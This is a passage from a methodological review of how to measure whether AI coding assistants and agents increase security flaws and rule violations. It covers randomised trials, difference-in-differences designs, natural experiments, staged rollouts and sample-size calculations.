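The overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The paid version's advantage over no AI was significant when tested by itself (p = 0.025), but not after correction for comparing three pairs of groups (p = 0.065). The clearest difference was in password storage, where a simple test with both Gemini groups combined gives a p-value of about 0.01. That is borderline when looking at five flaws.

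SQL injection vulnerabilities were less common with AI in this study, but in Perry and colleagues' trial, 36% of the AI group wrote code vulnerable to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the group without AI. The studies used different languages and tasks, but better models could plausibly explain the difference. If so, results from 2022 are a poor guide to current tools.

Programming experience did make a significant difference. Jost and colleagues report that an extra 4.9 years (one standard deviation) raised the odds of avoiding a given flaw by 43%, though the figure in their results table is 23%. The researchers could not assign experience, so this is only a correlation, and experienced developers may differ in other ways, such as the time they spent on the task. The link was also weak (a correlation of 0.2), and people who reported security experience scored slightly lower than those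 who didn't.

### How participants got into their groups

Jost and colleagues say that they "assigned" participants to groups, but do not say that they did so at random. Only one person at a time could use each paid account, for up to two days. If the researchers added people to the paid group whenever an account was free, its members could have differed from the others in when they signed up or which time slot they preferred. The groups did not differ significantly in age or programming experience, but they may still have differed in other ways.

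The researchers hid the comparison from participants after one person in a pilot withdrew on learning that they were in the group without AI. If people leave because they dislike their group, the remaining groups are no longer comparable, even if the original assignment was random.

Exclusions can cause the same problem. In all, 189 people completed the study, and the researchers removed 30 who said afterwards that they had not used the tools allowed to their group:

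- seven of 60 in the group without AI, for using it anyway
- 14 of 67 in the free group, for using another AI tool or none
- nine of 62 in the paid group, for the same reasons

People who break a ban on AI may be those who are struggling. Removing them would leave a stronger group without AI, which would hide a benefit of Gemini. Similarly, those who ignored Gemini may have been confident programmers who didn't need it, or people who couldn't get it to work.

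The scores of the 16 excluded people aren't published, but in an extreme case, including them could have reversed the order of the two groups. If all seven people removed from the group without AI had submitted working programs with perfect scores, that group's average would have risen from 1.81 to 2.22, just below the paid group's 2.26. If, in addition, all nine people removed from the paid group had scored zero, its average would have fallen to 1.92, below that of the group without AI.

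When some developers don't follow their assignment, the usual remedy is to analyse everyone in their assigned group anyway, which is called intention to treat. This keeps the groups that random assignment created, but it measures the effect of being offered or refused a tool, which is usually smaller than the effect of using it. A trial can report both effects.

Excluding rule-breakers doesn't guarantee a group without AI, because Jost and colleagues relied on participants' own reports of AI use. Only one of the 159 participants said they commonly used no AI tools, and 34 of the 47 scored people in the group without AI would have liked its help. Any secret use would have made the groups look more alike.

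### What a trial of this size can miss

Before starting, the researchers calculated how many people they needed for an 80% chance (the study's statistical power) of detecting a medium-sized effect. Given the spread of scores they later observed, a medium effect would be a gap of about 0.64 points between the best and worst of three evenly spaced groups. The observed gap between the no-AI and paid Gemini groups was 0.45 points, so the study was too small to reliably detect a gap that size.

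A simple 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about −0.01 to 0.91 points, so the data are compatible both with paid Gemini making no difference and with it preventing nearly one of the five flaws per program. The finding of "no significant difference" therefore doesn't show that the groups performed equally well.

To show that two groups are practically equal, researchers must first state the largest difference they would accept, as Sandoval and colleagues did, and then show that the whole interval lies within it. If the true difference were zero and scores varied as much as these, ruling out a difference of a quarter of a point in either direction would take about 300 people per group.

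### When only working programs count

AI can also change which programs researchers can score. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional developers attempt two Java tasks, one with Copilot running GPT-4o and one without AI. They randomised the order and the choice of task. On the harder task, which involved getting a user's permission to read their Gmail account, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot wrote working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it.

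If ten developers finish without AI and twenty finish with it, comparing only the working solutions means comparing the ten most successful developers in one group with the twenty most successful in the other. AI could make every developer's code safer and still look harmful, because it let weaker developers finish. Mousavi and colleagues also analysed solutions that needed only minor corrections, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A better main outcome is the share of all participants who produced working, secure code.

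That outcome would have shown no difference in this trial, because no solution to either task was fully secure. For example, nobody in either group checked that the server's name matched its certificate. Mousavi and colleagues could still compare individual mistakes, but the differences were tiny. An outdated security protocol, or no specified version, appeared in the work of 19 of 22 developers without Copilot and 18 of 22 with it.

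Only two of the 44 deliberately raised security with Copilot, although all 44 knew the researchers would assess it. When Mousavi and colleagues later added a request for a security review to the saved conversations, Copilot corrected the protocol in 13 of 14 cases. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues watched 15 engineers use Gemini CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, and none put security requirements in their first prompt. That study had no comparison group, but it suggests that trials of AI access measure people's prompting habits as well as the tool.

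### Trials with agents

There is less randomised evidence on agents. In December 2025, *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) described human studies of agentic coding as "emerging but sparse". Newer security trials may still use chat tools rather than agents. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) plan to have 60 freelancers repair vulnerable programs with and without a chatbot, and to run hidden security tests on the results. In their pilot with eight students, 8 of 16 repairs with AI and 7 of 16 without it passed the security tests.

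The closest model for a trial of agents comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), looked at speed rather than security. Developers listed real issues from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each issue whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when they could use it. Randomising issues instead of people means the same developers work under both conditions, so differences in skill largely cancel out.

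A second trial began in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code had become common, and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) considers its results unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Some were also less likely to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. The trial still randomised whether developers could use AI on each submitted task, but they had already held back many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

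### Assigning tickets at random

To compare agents with people directly, a company could randomise its tickets, which are recorded requests for a fix or a feature. Such a trial could work as follows:

1. Take every new ticket that both an agent and a person would be allowed to do, straight from the company's records, so that nobody can hold any back.
2. Record each ticket's risk level and finalise its description before anyone knows who will get it.
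3. Let a computer assign tickets to agents or people at random within each risk level.
4. Give both groups the same rules, access and deadline, and log their commands in the same way.
5. Have reviewers who don't know the author check the first submitted version for violations.
6. Count every ticket in its original group, even if someone else finishes it.

The last step is easy to get wrong because agents sometimes fail and people take over. In this invented example, agents and people are equally careful. Each group gets 900 easy tickets, with a violation rate of 2%, and 100 hard ones, with a rate of 8%. The agents give up on all their hard tickets, and people finish them.

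| Method of counting | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| By who finished the ticket | 18 of 900 (2.0%) | 34 of 1,100 (3.1%) |
| By original assignment | 26 of 1,000 (2.6%) | 26 of 1,000 (2.6%) |

Counting violations by who finished each ticket makes people look about 50% worse than agents, but only because people took over the hard tickets. Counting by who was first assigned each ticket correctly shows no difference. Managers choose whether to send a ticket to an agent first, and this method measures the result of that choice, including any work a person does to finish the ticket. The company should also report how many tickets each group failed to finish, since an abandoned ticket is a failure even though it contains no violations.

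The company must also decide whether the human group may use AI. Banning it gives the cleanest comparison, but METR's experience suggests that developers would resist a ban. *Echoes of AI* (2025), a study of how easily developers can maintain AI-assisted code, also predicted that developers without prior AI exposure would become harder to find. Letting people use their normal tools is more practical, but the trial would then compare an agent working alone with a person who has AI help. Adding a third group could separate the two comparisons, but the trial would need 50% more tickets.

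The result would apply only to eligible tickets, not to work the company reserves for people. The two groups could also affect each other when they work on the same code, because agents tend to copy insecure patterns they find nearby. Running the trial across many separate projects and assigning each to one group would limit this but require far more data.

### How many tickets it would take

Violations are rare, so the trial would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number is

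tickets per group = 7.85 × [a × (1 − a) + b × (1 − b)] ÷ (a − b)²

where a and b are the two violation rates. If one group breaks a rule in 2% of tickets and the other in 3%,

7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 3,800

| Violation rates | Tickets per group |
|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 290 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 |
| 2% and 3% | 3,800 |
| 0.2% and 0.3% | 39,000 |

A company with 500 eligible tickets a month would need about 15 months to distinguish a 2% violation rate from a 3% one, and it would probably want to replace its agent before then. It could keep the same version throughout and get a result for an outdated agent, or update the agent during the trial and get an average over several versions.

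Even 3,800 tickets per group may be too few. If a fifth of the tickets end up with the other group, an analysis by original assignment will show a gap of about 0.8 percentage points instead of the true 1 point, and the trial will need roughly 6,000 tickets per group. Tickets done by the same developer also aren't fully independent. If 40 developers each did 95 tickets, a correlation of only 0.01 between one developer's tickets would nearly double the variance of the human rate.

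A trial can be much smaller if it measures a more common outcome. A company could count every confirmed breach of its coding rules, not just serious ones, and might then find rates nearer 20%. But the group with fewer minor breaches won't necessarily have fewer serious ones.

### Violations too rare for a trial

Some of the worst violations, such as deleting a live database, may never happen during a trial. If an agent completes 1,000 tasks without one, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 independent tasks is 0.997 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 5%. A useful shortcut is

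upper 95% limit after no violations ≈ 3 ÷ number of tasks

A rate of 0.3% would mean 30 violations in every 10,000 tasks, which few companies would accept. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tasks with no violations. The shortcut also assumes that the company notices every violation. If it detects only half of them, the upper limit after 1,000 tasks doubles to 0.6%.

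For these events, a company could stage the dangerous situation in a copy of its systems, where mistakes would do no real damage. It might leave a working password in a file that the task doesn't require, or include a clean-up step that would delete live data if followed carelessly. Randomly assigning agents and developers to the same staged tasks would produce enough violations to compare. Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands used this approach to compare human approval with automated checks. As with security benchmarks, the resulting rates would apply only to tasks where the mistake is possible.

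## Projects that gain or lose access to AI tools

Access to AI tools often changes outside experiments, such as when a project starts using an agent, a government bans a chatbot, or a company gives some teams a tool months before others. Researchers can compare the affected projects or people with others over the same months. This can show whether adopting agents raises a project's total number of flaws, which a comparison of individual pull requests can't. Like most randomised trials, these studies compare work with and without access to AI, not agents with people.

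### Difference-in-differences

The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that adopted a tool with the change over the same period in a group that did not. In this invented example, a scanner counts the warnings in an average project from each group.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that adopt an agent | 100 | 150 | +50 |
| Other projects | 80 | 100 | +20 |

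effect = (150 − 100) − (100 − 80) = 30 warnings

Comparing only the adopters before and after would show an increase of 50 warnings, but the other projects gained 20 without an agent. Comparing the two groups only at the later date would also show a gap of 50, but the adopters had 20 more warnings at the start.

The calculation assumes that the adopters would also have gained 20 warnings without the agent. This parallel-trends assumption allows the groups to start with different numbers of warnings. It would fail if teams tended to adopt an agent just as they began a large new feature, because their warnings would have risen faster anyway. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the agent, so researchers check whether warnings changed at similar rates in both groups in the months before adoption. This check would miss the effect of a new feature started in the same month as the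 agent.

The assumption also depends on whether one measures changes in number of warnings or in percentages. In the example, warnings grew by 50% among adopters and 25% among the others, so the proportional effect is 1.50 ÷ 1.25 = 1.20, or 20% more warnings. If the other projects had gone from 40 to 60 warnings, they would still have gained 20, and the effect would still be 30 warnings. But warnings would have grown by 50% in both groups, so the proportional effect would be zero. Most published studies use percentages. The choice matters less when the groups start at similar levels.

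Projects usually adopt AI tools at different times, which researchers call staggered adoption. A project that adopts in July can serve as a comparison for one that adopts in May, but only until July. Older methods also compared new adopters with projects that had already adopted, which can hide an effect that builds up over time. Suppose an agent adds 10 warnings to a project in every month of use, and project A adopts it in May and project B in July. Both gain 10 warnings in July, so comparing B with A would suggest that the agent had no effect.

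A newer method by the economists Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess avoids this by using only months without the tool to estimate each project's usual violation rate and the general trend. It then predicts the rate each adopter would have had in later months without the tool, and subtracts that prediction from the actual rate.

### Projects that began using agents

The largest study of this kind on agents is *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* by Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026). They followed open-source projects from January 2024 to November 2025 and treated the first pull request by an identifiable agent as the date of adoption. They compared 401 adopters that showed no sign of an AI code editor, called "agent-first" projects, with 606 similar projects that had not adopted an agent. They compared another 117 adopters, which had already used an AI editor, with 73 projects.

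| Average change after adoption | Agent-first | AI editor first |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added per month | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings from a code scanner | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Code complexity | +35% | +43% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 18% figure is about 7% to 29%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Complexity here means how hard the code is for a person to follow, as scored by the scanner SonarQube.

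Some of the extra output may come from how the study selected projects. Adopters needed at least ten agent pull requests by the end of the study, which excluded projects that tried an agent once and then became inactive. The comparison projects did not have to meet a similar requirement for later activity. The month of adoption also always includes submitted work, and it shows the largest jump, with the number of lines added rising by about 216%. These rules affect the output figures most directly, but a project that stays active also has more opportunities to accumulate warnings.

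### A total is not a rate per line

Agarwal and colleagues took their definitions from *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of the AI code editor Cursor. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* defines warnings as the total number of reliability, maintainability and security issues in the whole project in a given month. This number is not per 1,000 lines of code, and it includes warnings in code older than the agent.

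A total can rise simply because a project has more code. Take an invented project with 100,000 lines and 1,000 warnings that normally adds 5,000 lines a month. An agent raises that by 77%, to 8,850. Ignoring deletions, the project looks like this after six months:

| | Lines | Warnings per 1,000 lines | Total warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the agent | 130,000 | 10 | 1,300 |
| With the agent, same density | 153,100 | 10 | 1,531 (+18%) |
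| With the agent, density 18% higher | 153,100 | 11.8 | 1,807 (+39%) |

In the second row, the agent's code is no worse than the code people wrote before, but the total number of warnings still rises by 18%. In the third, the whole project has more warnings per line. Both cases mean more work for the team handling the warnings, but only the third would suggest that agents write worse code.

The published 18% does not match either row exactly, because the analysis also adjusts for the number of lines in each project. If this adjustment works, the 18% is the increase relative to a project that grew to the same size without the agent, which is closer to a rise in density. The total would then have risen by more than 18%.

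The Cursor study gives reason to doubt that the adjustment works so well. It also includes lines of code as a control, and its main estimate was a 30% increase in warnings. But He and colleagues also fitted a second model, which tracks how a project's size, output and warnings affect one another from month to month. In that model, growth in the code accounted for most of the change in warnings, and Cursor itself had no detectable effect on them (a 95% interval from about −7% to +6%), though complexity was still 9% higher. They conclude that projects using Cursor may not produce more issues than other projects growing at the same speed. Agarwal and colleagues report no such model, so code growth could explain much of their 18% too.

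Neither study gives a separate result for security, and a change in total warnings may not reflect a change in security issues, because most issues that code scanners report concern maintenance, as in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*. If security issues made up 2% of a project's warnings, doubling them would raise the total by only 2%. They could also halve while the total rose by 18%.

### How comparable the other projects were

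Agarwal and colleagues chose comparison projects by propensity score, based on each project's past activity. The models that produced these scores separated adopters from other projects almost perfectly, with an AUC between 0.92 and 0.99. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen adopter higher than a randomly chosen non-adopter, so guessing gives 0.5 and complete separation gives 1.

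A high AUC, though useful for predicting adoption, is a warning sign in a model meant to find comparable projects because it suggests that few non-adopters look like adopters. Matches may still exist in a large enough pool. The team sampled up to 10,000 candidates for each month. In a full sample, an average of 800 candidates would outscore a given adopter at an AUC of 0.92, and 100 would at 0.99. But these averages come mostly from the adopters with low scores, and a very active project that was almost certain to adopt may have had no real equivalent. A balance check on the matched projects would help settle this, but the paper doesn't include one. The AUC in the Cursor study was lower, at 0.83 to 0.91, which leaves more overlap.

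Agarwal and colleagues also found isolated significant differences in warnings and complexity between adopters and the other projects before the first agent pull request, which they call "concerning". In projects that already had an AI editor, complexity was significantly higher than predicted two months before adoption. If these projects were already becoming more complex for other reasons, the study overestimates the agent's effect. It could also underestimate the effect if developers were using an agent on their own machines before its first labelled pull request, because some of the effect would then fall in the period counted as before adoption.

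In a later analysis of the same projects, *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) divided the agent-first adopters by whether they had saved instructions or settings for AI tools in the project. Warnings rose by 24% in projects without such files and by 14% in projects with them. The projects without these files also had elevated warnings before adoption.

The gap between 24% and 14% is weak evidence that instruction files prevent flaws, because it is less than one standard error if the two estimates are independent. The projects with files were also much more popular, averaging 4,907 stars against 831, and some may have added the files only after adopting an agent. The team presents the result as a hypothesis.

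Hidden AI use among the comparison projects probably makes all these effects look too small, much as unlabelled AI commits shrink a gap in leak rates. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, found signs of AI in 8 of their 90 matched comparison projects and correct for this by dividing the estimated effect by the share of comparison projects without AI. The same correction would raise the 18% to about 20%, or to about 31% if 40% of the comparison projects had secretly begun using agents.

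Only AI use that begins or grows during the study has this effect. If a comparison project used AI equally throughout, the effect of that use is already in the project's baseline and drops out of the calculation. In 2025, though, growing use is the more realistic assumption.

### Cursor projects and Java projects

The studies by He and colleagues and by Larsen and Moghaddam use the same method as the agent study but identify adoption through files and commit messages.

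| | Agarwal and colleagues (agent-first) | He and colleagues | Larsen and Moghaddam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters and comparison projects | 401 and 606 | 806 and 1,380 | 74 and 77 |
| Sign of adoption | Agent's first pull request | Cursor settings file | AI settings file or co-author line |
| Code | Lines added per month +77% | Lines added per month +29% | Total lines +13% |
| Flaws | Total warnings +18% | Total warnings +30% | Total architectural smells +1% (not significant) |

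In the Cursor study, the extra output lasted only two months, while the additional warnings remained. One would expect this because the warnings are counted as a total, and code written during those months stays in the project along with its flaws. The projects that adopted Cursor and the comparison projects also passed a test for similar trends before adoption, so this study's evidence for a rise in warnings is stronger than the agent study's.

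A Cursor settings file doesn't show how much anyone used the tool. When He and colleagues kept only projects in which the people who edited these files had made at least 80% of the commits, the increases in warnings and complexity were larger, as expected if Cursor caused them. Up to 382 of the 806 adopters may have used other AI tools, mostly GitHub Copilot. The study therefore estimates the effect of adding Cursor to whatever developers were already using, not of moving from no AI to AI.

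Larsen and Moghaddam counted architectural smells, which are faults in how the parts of a program depend on each other, such as two packages that each need the other. Adopters' code grew by 12.8% compared with the other projects, while the number of smells hardly changed. Smells per 1,000 lines therefore fell by a statistically significant 6.7% (p = 0.004). Larsen and Moghaddam warn against interpreting this drop as evidence that AI improves software architecture.

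The finding that the number of smells hardly changed is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from about −8% to +11%, so smells may have grown almost as fast as the code. The study also lost 29 of its 180 matched projects, partly because the scanner ran out of memory on large ones. Under worst-case assumptions about the missing projects, the fall in smell density is no longer distinguishable from zero.

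Larsen and Moghaddam also compare the Cursor study's 30% rise in warnings with its 28.6% rise in lines and infer that the code became slightly worse per line. But the 28.6% is the rise in lines added each month. A project's total size grows by much less than that at first, so the two percentages can't be compared directly.

Evidence from companies is more limited. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, has summarised preliminary results from the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, who analysed its data on 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. They found that coding became faster, code quality did not appear to suffer, and the number of features shipped did not rise significantly. Jellyfish doesn't explain in the summary how they measured quality, so the result can't confirm or contradict the rise in warnings on GitHub. Jellyfish adds that many companies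 give AI lower-risk work, such as old bugs and maintenance, which could keep flaws down regardless of the tool's quality.

### A change that happened everywhere

A before-and-after comparison can mislead even when it follows the same people. Awan (2026) studied 669 developers in 103 projects before and after agents arrived. Their code reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. Agents probably did not cause this apparent complacency, because the same changes appeared among 228 developers in projects without agents. A 76.8% increase in the length of pull request descriptions did appear to follow adoption.

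A violation count that depends on reviewers can fall because reviewers everywhere have become more permissive. A company that adopted agents during those months might then credit the agents with an improvement. Difference-in-differences removes this error as long as reviewers' standards change equally in projects with and without a change in access to agents.

Reviewers may become less strict with agents' work over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests, covering 11,429 reviews. Over time, they approved agents' work more often and people's work less often. The agents may simply have improved, as the study acknowledges. But if reviewers became less strict only with agents, recorded flaws would fall most where agents do the most work, and comparing those projects with ones that don't use agents would not correct for this.

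The same problem would arise if a company installed a new scanner on the day it introduced agents. Suppose the chance of detecting a violation rises from 50% to 70% in the teams that get agents and stays at 50% elsewhere. Recorded violations in the teams with agents would rise by 40% even if nobody's behaviour changed.

### Bans, cut-offs and offers

Projects choose when to adopt an agent, and their reasons may also affect the number of flaws. A natural experiment avoids this problem because an outside event or rule changes access to a tool for reasons unrelated to the outcome studied. Researchers have found several natural experiments in software development, and some large firms have offered tools to randomly chosen staff.

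| What changed access | What researchers measured | Assumption that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's ban on ChatGPT, 2023 | Activity on GitHub | Developers in Italy would otherwise have worked like those elsewhere, and few got round the ban |
| A popularity cut-off for free Copilot | Coding and project management | Nothing else relevant changes at the cut-off |
| Random offers of Copilot at three firms | Completed tasks and successful builds | The offer affects work only through use of the tool |
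| The date of a firm's contract review | Employment | The date is unrelated to the firm's hiring plans |

Italy's ban on ChatGPT lasted four weeks. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) compared GitHub users in Italy with those in France and Portugal (88,022 in total), from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. They counted new projects, commits and pull requests, and estimate that losing ChatGPT reduced this activity by 6.4%. They say their checks make it unlikely that switching to other AI tools, or using a VPN to appear to be abroad, materially affected the result.

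An earlier study by Kreitmeir and Raschky, which Bonabi and colleagues describe, compared only the four days before the ban with the four days after it began. It found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, and less experienced users' work improved. The longer study would capture slower effects, but it leaves more time for something else to change in one of the three countries. Neither study shows what happened to security flaws, and both concern ChatGPT in 2023, which was a chatbot, not a coding agent.

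In the second case, GitHub has given free Copilot access to maintainers of popular open-source projects, using a cut-off in a ranking to decide who qualifies. Maintainers just above and just below the cut-off should be very similar, so researchers can compare them as if free access had been assigned at random. According to Bonabi and colleagues, a study by Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers with Copilot access spent more effort on code and less on managing projects. The comparison would fail if the same cut-off also determined other benefits, or if maintainers could deliberately move their project above it. The results apply only to maintainers near the cut-off, who are unlikely to resemble beginners or company staff.

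In large firms, the legal and security departments must approve a new tool before developers can use it. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) compares firms that went through this review for Copilot earlier with those that went through it later. The same comparison would suit a study of violations, but a firm with strict security rules may take longer over its review and also have fewer violations. Difference-in-differences removes such a gap in violations between firms if it is constant, but not if it is already shrinking or growing.

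### From the effect of an offer to the effect of use

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, used random variation in who received Copilot, or when, at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. At the time, Copilot suggested code as people typed.

Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks, and reminders months later raised the figure to 42.5%. Researchers therefore start with an intention-to-treat comparison of everyone who received the offer and everyone who didn't, and then scale the result:

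effect of use = effect of the offer on the outcome ÷ effect of the offer on use

Suppose a company that keeps a violation log randomly offers an agent to 1,000 of its 2,000 developers. In the next quarter, 60% of the developers with the offer use an agent, and so do 10% of those without it, who get access some other way.

| | Offered | Not offered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use an agent | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
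| Violations per developer | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

If the offer of an agent adds 0.10 violations per developer and raises the share of developers who use one by 50 percentage points, the effect of use is 0.10 ÷ 0.50 = 0.20 extra violations per developer. This estimate applies to people who use an agent because of the offer, not to those who would have used one anyway or those who never would. Dividing by 0.50 also doubles the uncertainty. If violations occurred independently, the 95% interval would be about 0.01 to 0.19 for the offer and 0.02 to 0.38 for use. With Microsoft's initial difference in use of 8 percentage points, the calculation would multiply any chance error by 12.5.

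The formula works only if the offer affects violations solely through use of the tool. At Accenture, developers who were offered Copilot also attended a training session on it, and their managers encouraged them to use it. If a company combined an offer with a lesson on its security rules, the lesson could reduce violations among people who never opened the agent, and the formula would wrongly count that reduction as an effect of the agent.

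The same division helps check the result from Italy. If 25% of the Italian developers had used ChatGPT and all of them stopped, a 6.4% average fall in activity would mean a fall of about 26% among users, assuming they had been as active as everyone else. If half of the users evaded the ban, the fall among those who stopped would have to be about 51%, which is hard to believe. The effect is plausible only if ChatGPT was already widely used and most users obeyed the ban.

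Cui and colleagues estimate that using Copilot increased completed tasks by 26%, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%. Their only measure of quality was whether the code compiled. The share of successful builds fell by 17% at Accenture and hardly changed at Microsoft. A failed build is not a rule violation, and the developer usually notices it straight away.

These data also allow a rare test of difference-in-differences, because Cui and colleagues applied the method to the same developers without using the random assignment.

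| Effect of Copilot on completed tasks | Difference-in-differences | Using the random offer |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +8% | +27% |
| Accenture | +53% | +18% |

The method gave a much lower figure at one firm and a much higher one at the other. Some of this may be chance, since the estimates from the random offers are imprecise. But given these results, one can't assume that the error in a study such as the one on agent adoption runs in a particular direction.

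The review *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports productivity gains of 20% to 60% in controlled trials, 15% to 30% in workplace trials, and generally less in natural experiments. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that large gains on individual tasks led to smaller gains in released software, so violations per commit and per release could move in opposite directions.

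None of these studies measured confirmed security flaws or broken rules, so their designs are more useful for this subject than their results. The studies of agents and Cursor include security issues in a broader total, the Java study covers program structure, and the others measure output, review habits, builds or employment.

### Staged rollouts and a company's violation log

A company that plans to give every team an agent can still compare teams with and without one by staggering the rollout. For example, a company with 40 similar teams could randomly choose 20 to get the agent now and give it to the other 20 three months later. The figures below are invented monthly averages per team for the three months before and after the first group starts.

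| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Violations before | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Violations after | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Tasks before | 80 | 80 |
| Tasks after | 110 | 84 |
| Violations per 100 tasks after | 4.7 | 5.0 |

The agent adds (5.2 − 4.0) − (4.2 − 4.0) = 1.0 violation per team per month. The company also needs the number of violations per 100 tasks, which falls from 5.0 to 4.7 in the first group and stays at 5.0 in the second.

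Even this rollout would be too small to show whether the tools increase violations. The log would contain about 1,040 violations over the six months, and if they occurred independently, the 95% interval for additional violations would run from about −0.1 to 2.1 per team per month. Violations within a team are rarely independent, so the true uncertainty is greater. A longer gap between the groups would help, if managers would accept the delay.

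The company should start recording violations in the same way across all teams several months before the first team gets access, so that closer monitoring doesn't begin at the same time as agent use. Scanning all merged code for secrets would work, but logging an agent's commands would not, because there is no equivalent record from before the rollout. Before the first team gets access, the company should also settle the list of rules and commit to analysing each team by its assigned start date, even if some teams start late.

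Studying the effect of access to an AI tool requires a list of everyone who could use it, including people who never do. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and Copilot's command-line tool, had such a list and usage logs. Studies based on public projects have no such list and can't cleanly separate people who declined a tool from people who used it without leaving a trace.

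When all developers get agents at once, there is no group without them for comparison. The company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) told its whole research and development staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. Such a target could also distort the number of violations per pull request, since developers could meet it by splitting their work into smaller pull requests.

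### When the service goes down

An outage cuts off access to an agent without warning, usually for reasons unrelated to what any team is working on. A company could compare violations by teams that normally rely on the agent with violations by teams that rarely use it, both during the outage and during the same hours in other weeks. If violations fall among the teams that rely on the agent, relative to the other teams, the agent was probably contributing to them.

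Much of the fall in violations could come from people doing less work, so the company would again need to check both the total and the rate per task. Developers might also put off the tasks they usually give to agents until the next day, which changes the mix of work. The log should date each violation by when it occurred, not when a scanner found it, and the comparison should include a few days after the service returns. If developers switch to another agent, the outage changes little, and the company has to divide the change in violations by the actual fall in agent use, as with an offer.

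An outage caused by heavy demand is less random because it tends to happen at the busiest times, when people may also make more mistakes. Comparing heavy and light users during the same hours removes this problem only if both groups are equally busy.

The main limitation is that outages are short. If a company records 20 violations in a working day, a four-hour outage covers about 10. A fall of 30% would mean three fewer, which could easily happen by chance. An 80% chance of detecting a fall that large would require roughly nine such outages, enough to cover a period in which the company would normally expect about 90 violations. This approach could work for common problems that a scanner dates precisely, such as passwords in code, but not for deleted databases.

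An outage also provides narrower evidence than a rollout, because it shows only how developers who are used to an agent work for a few hours without one. They may work less carefully than they did before they had it, or more slowly and with more attention. Either way, the company could not learn from the outage what its violation total would be if it had never adopted agents.
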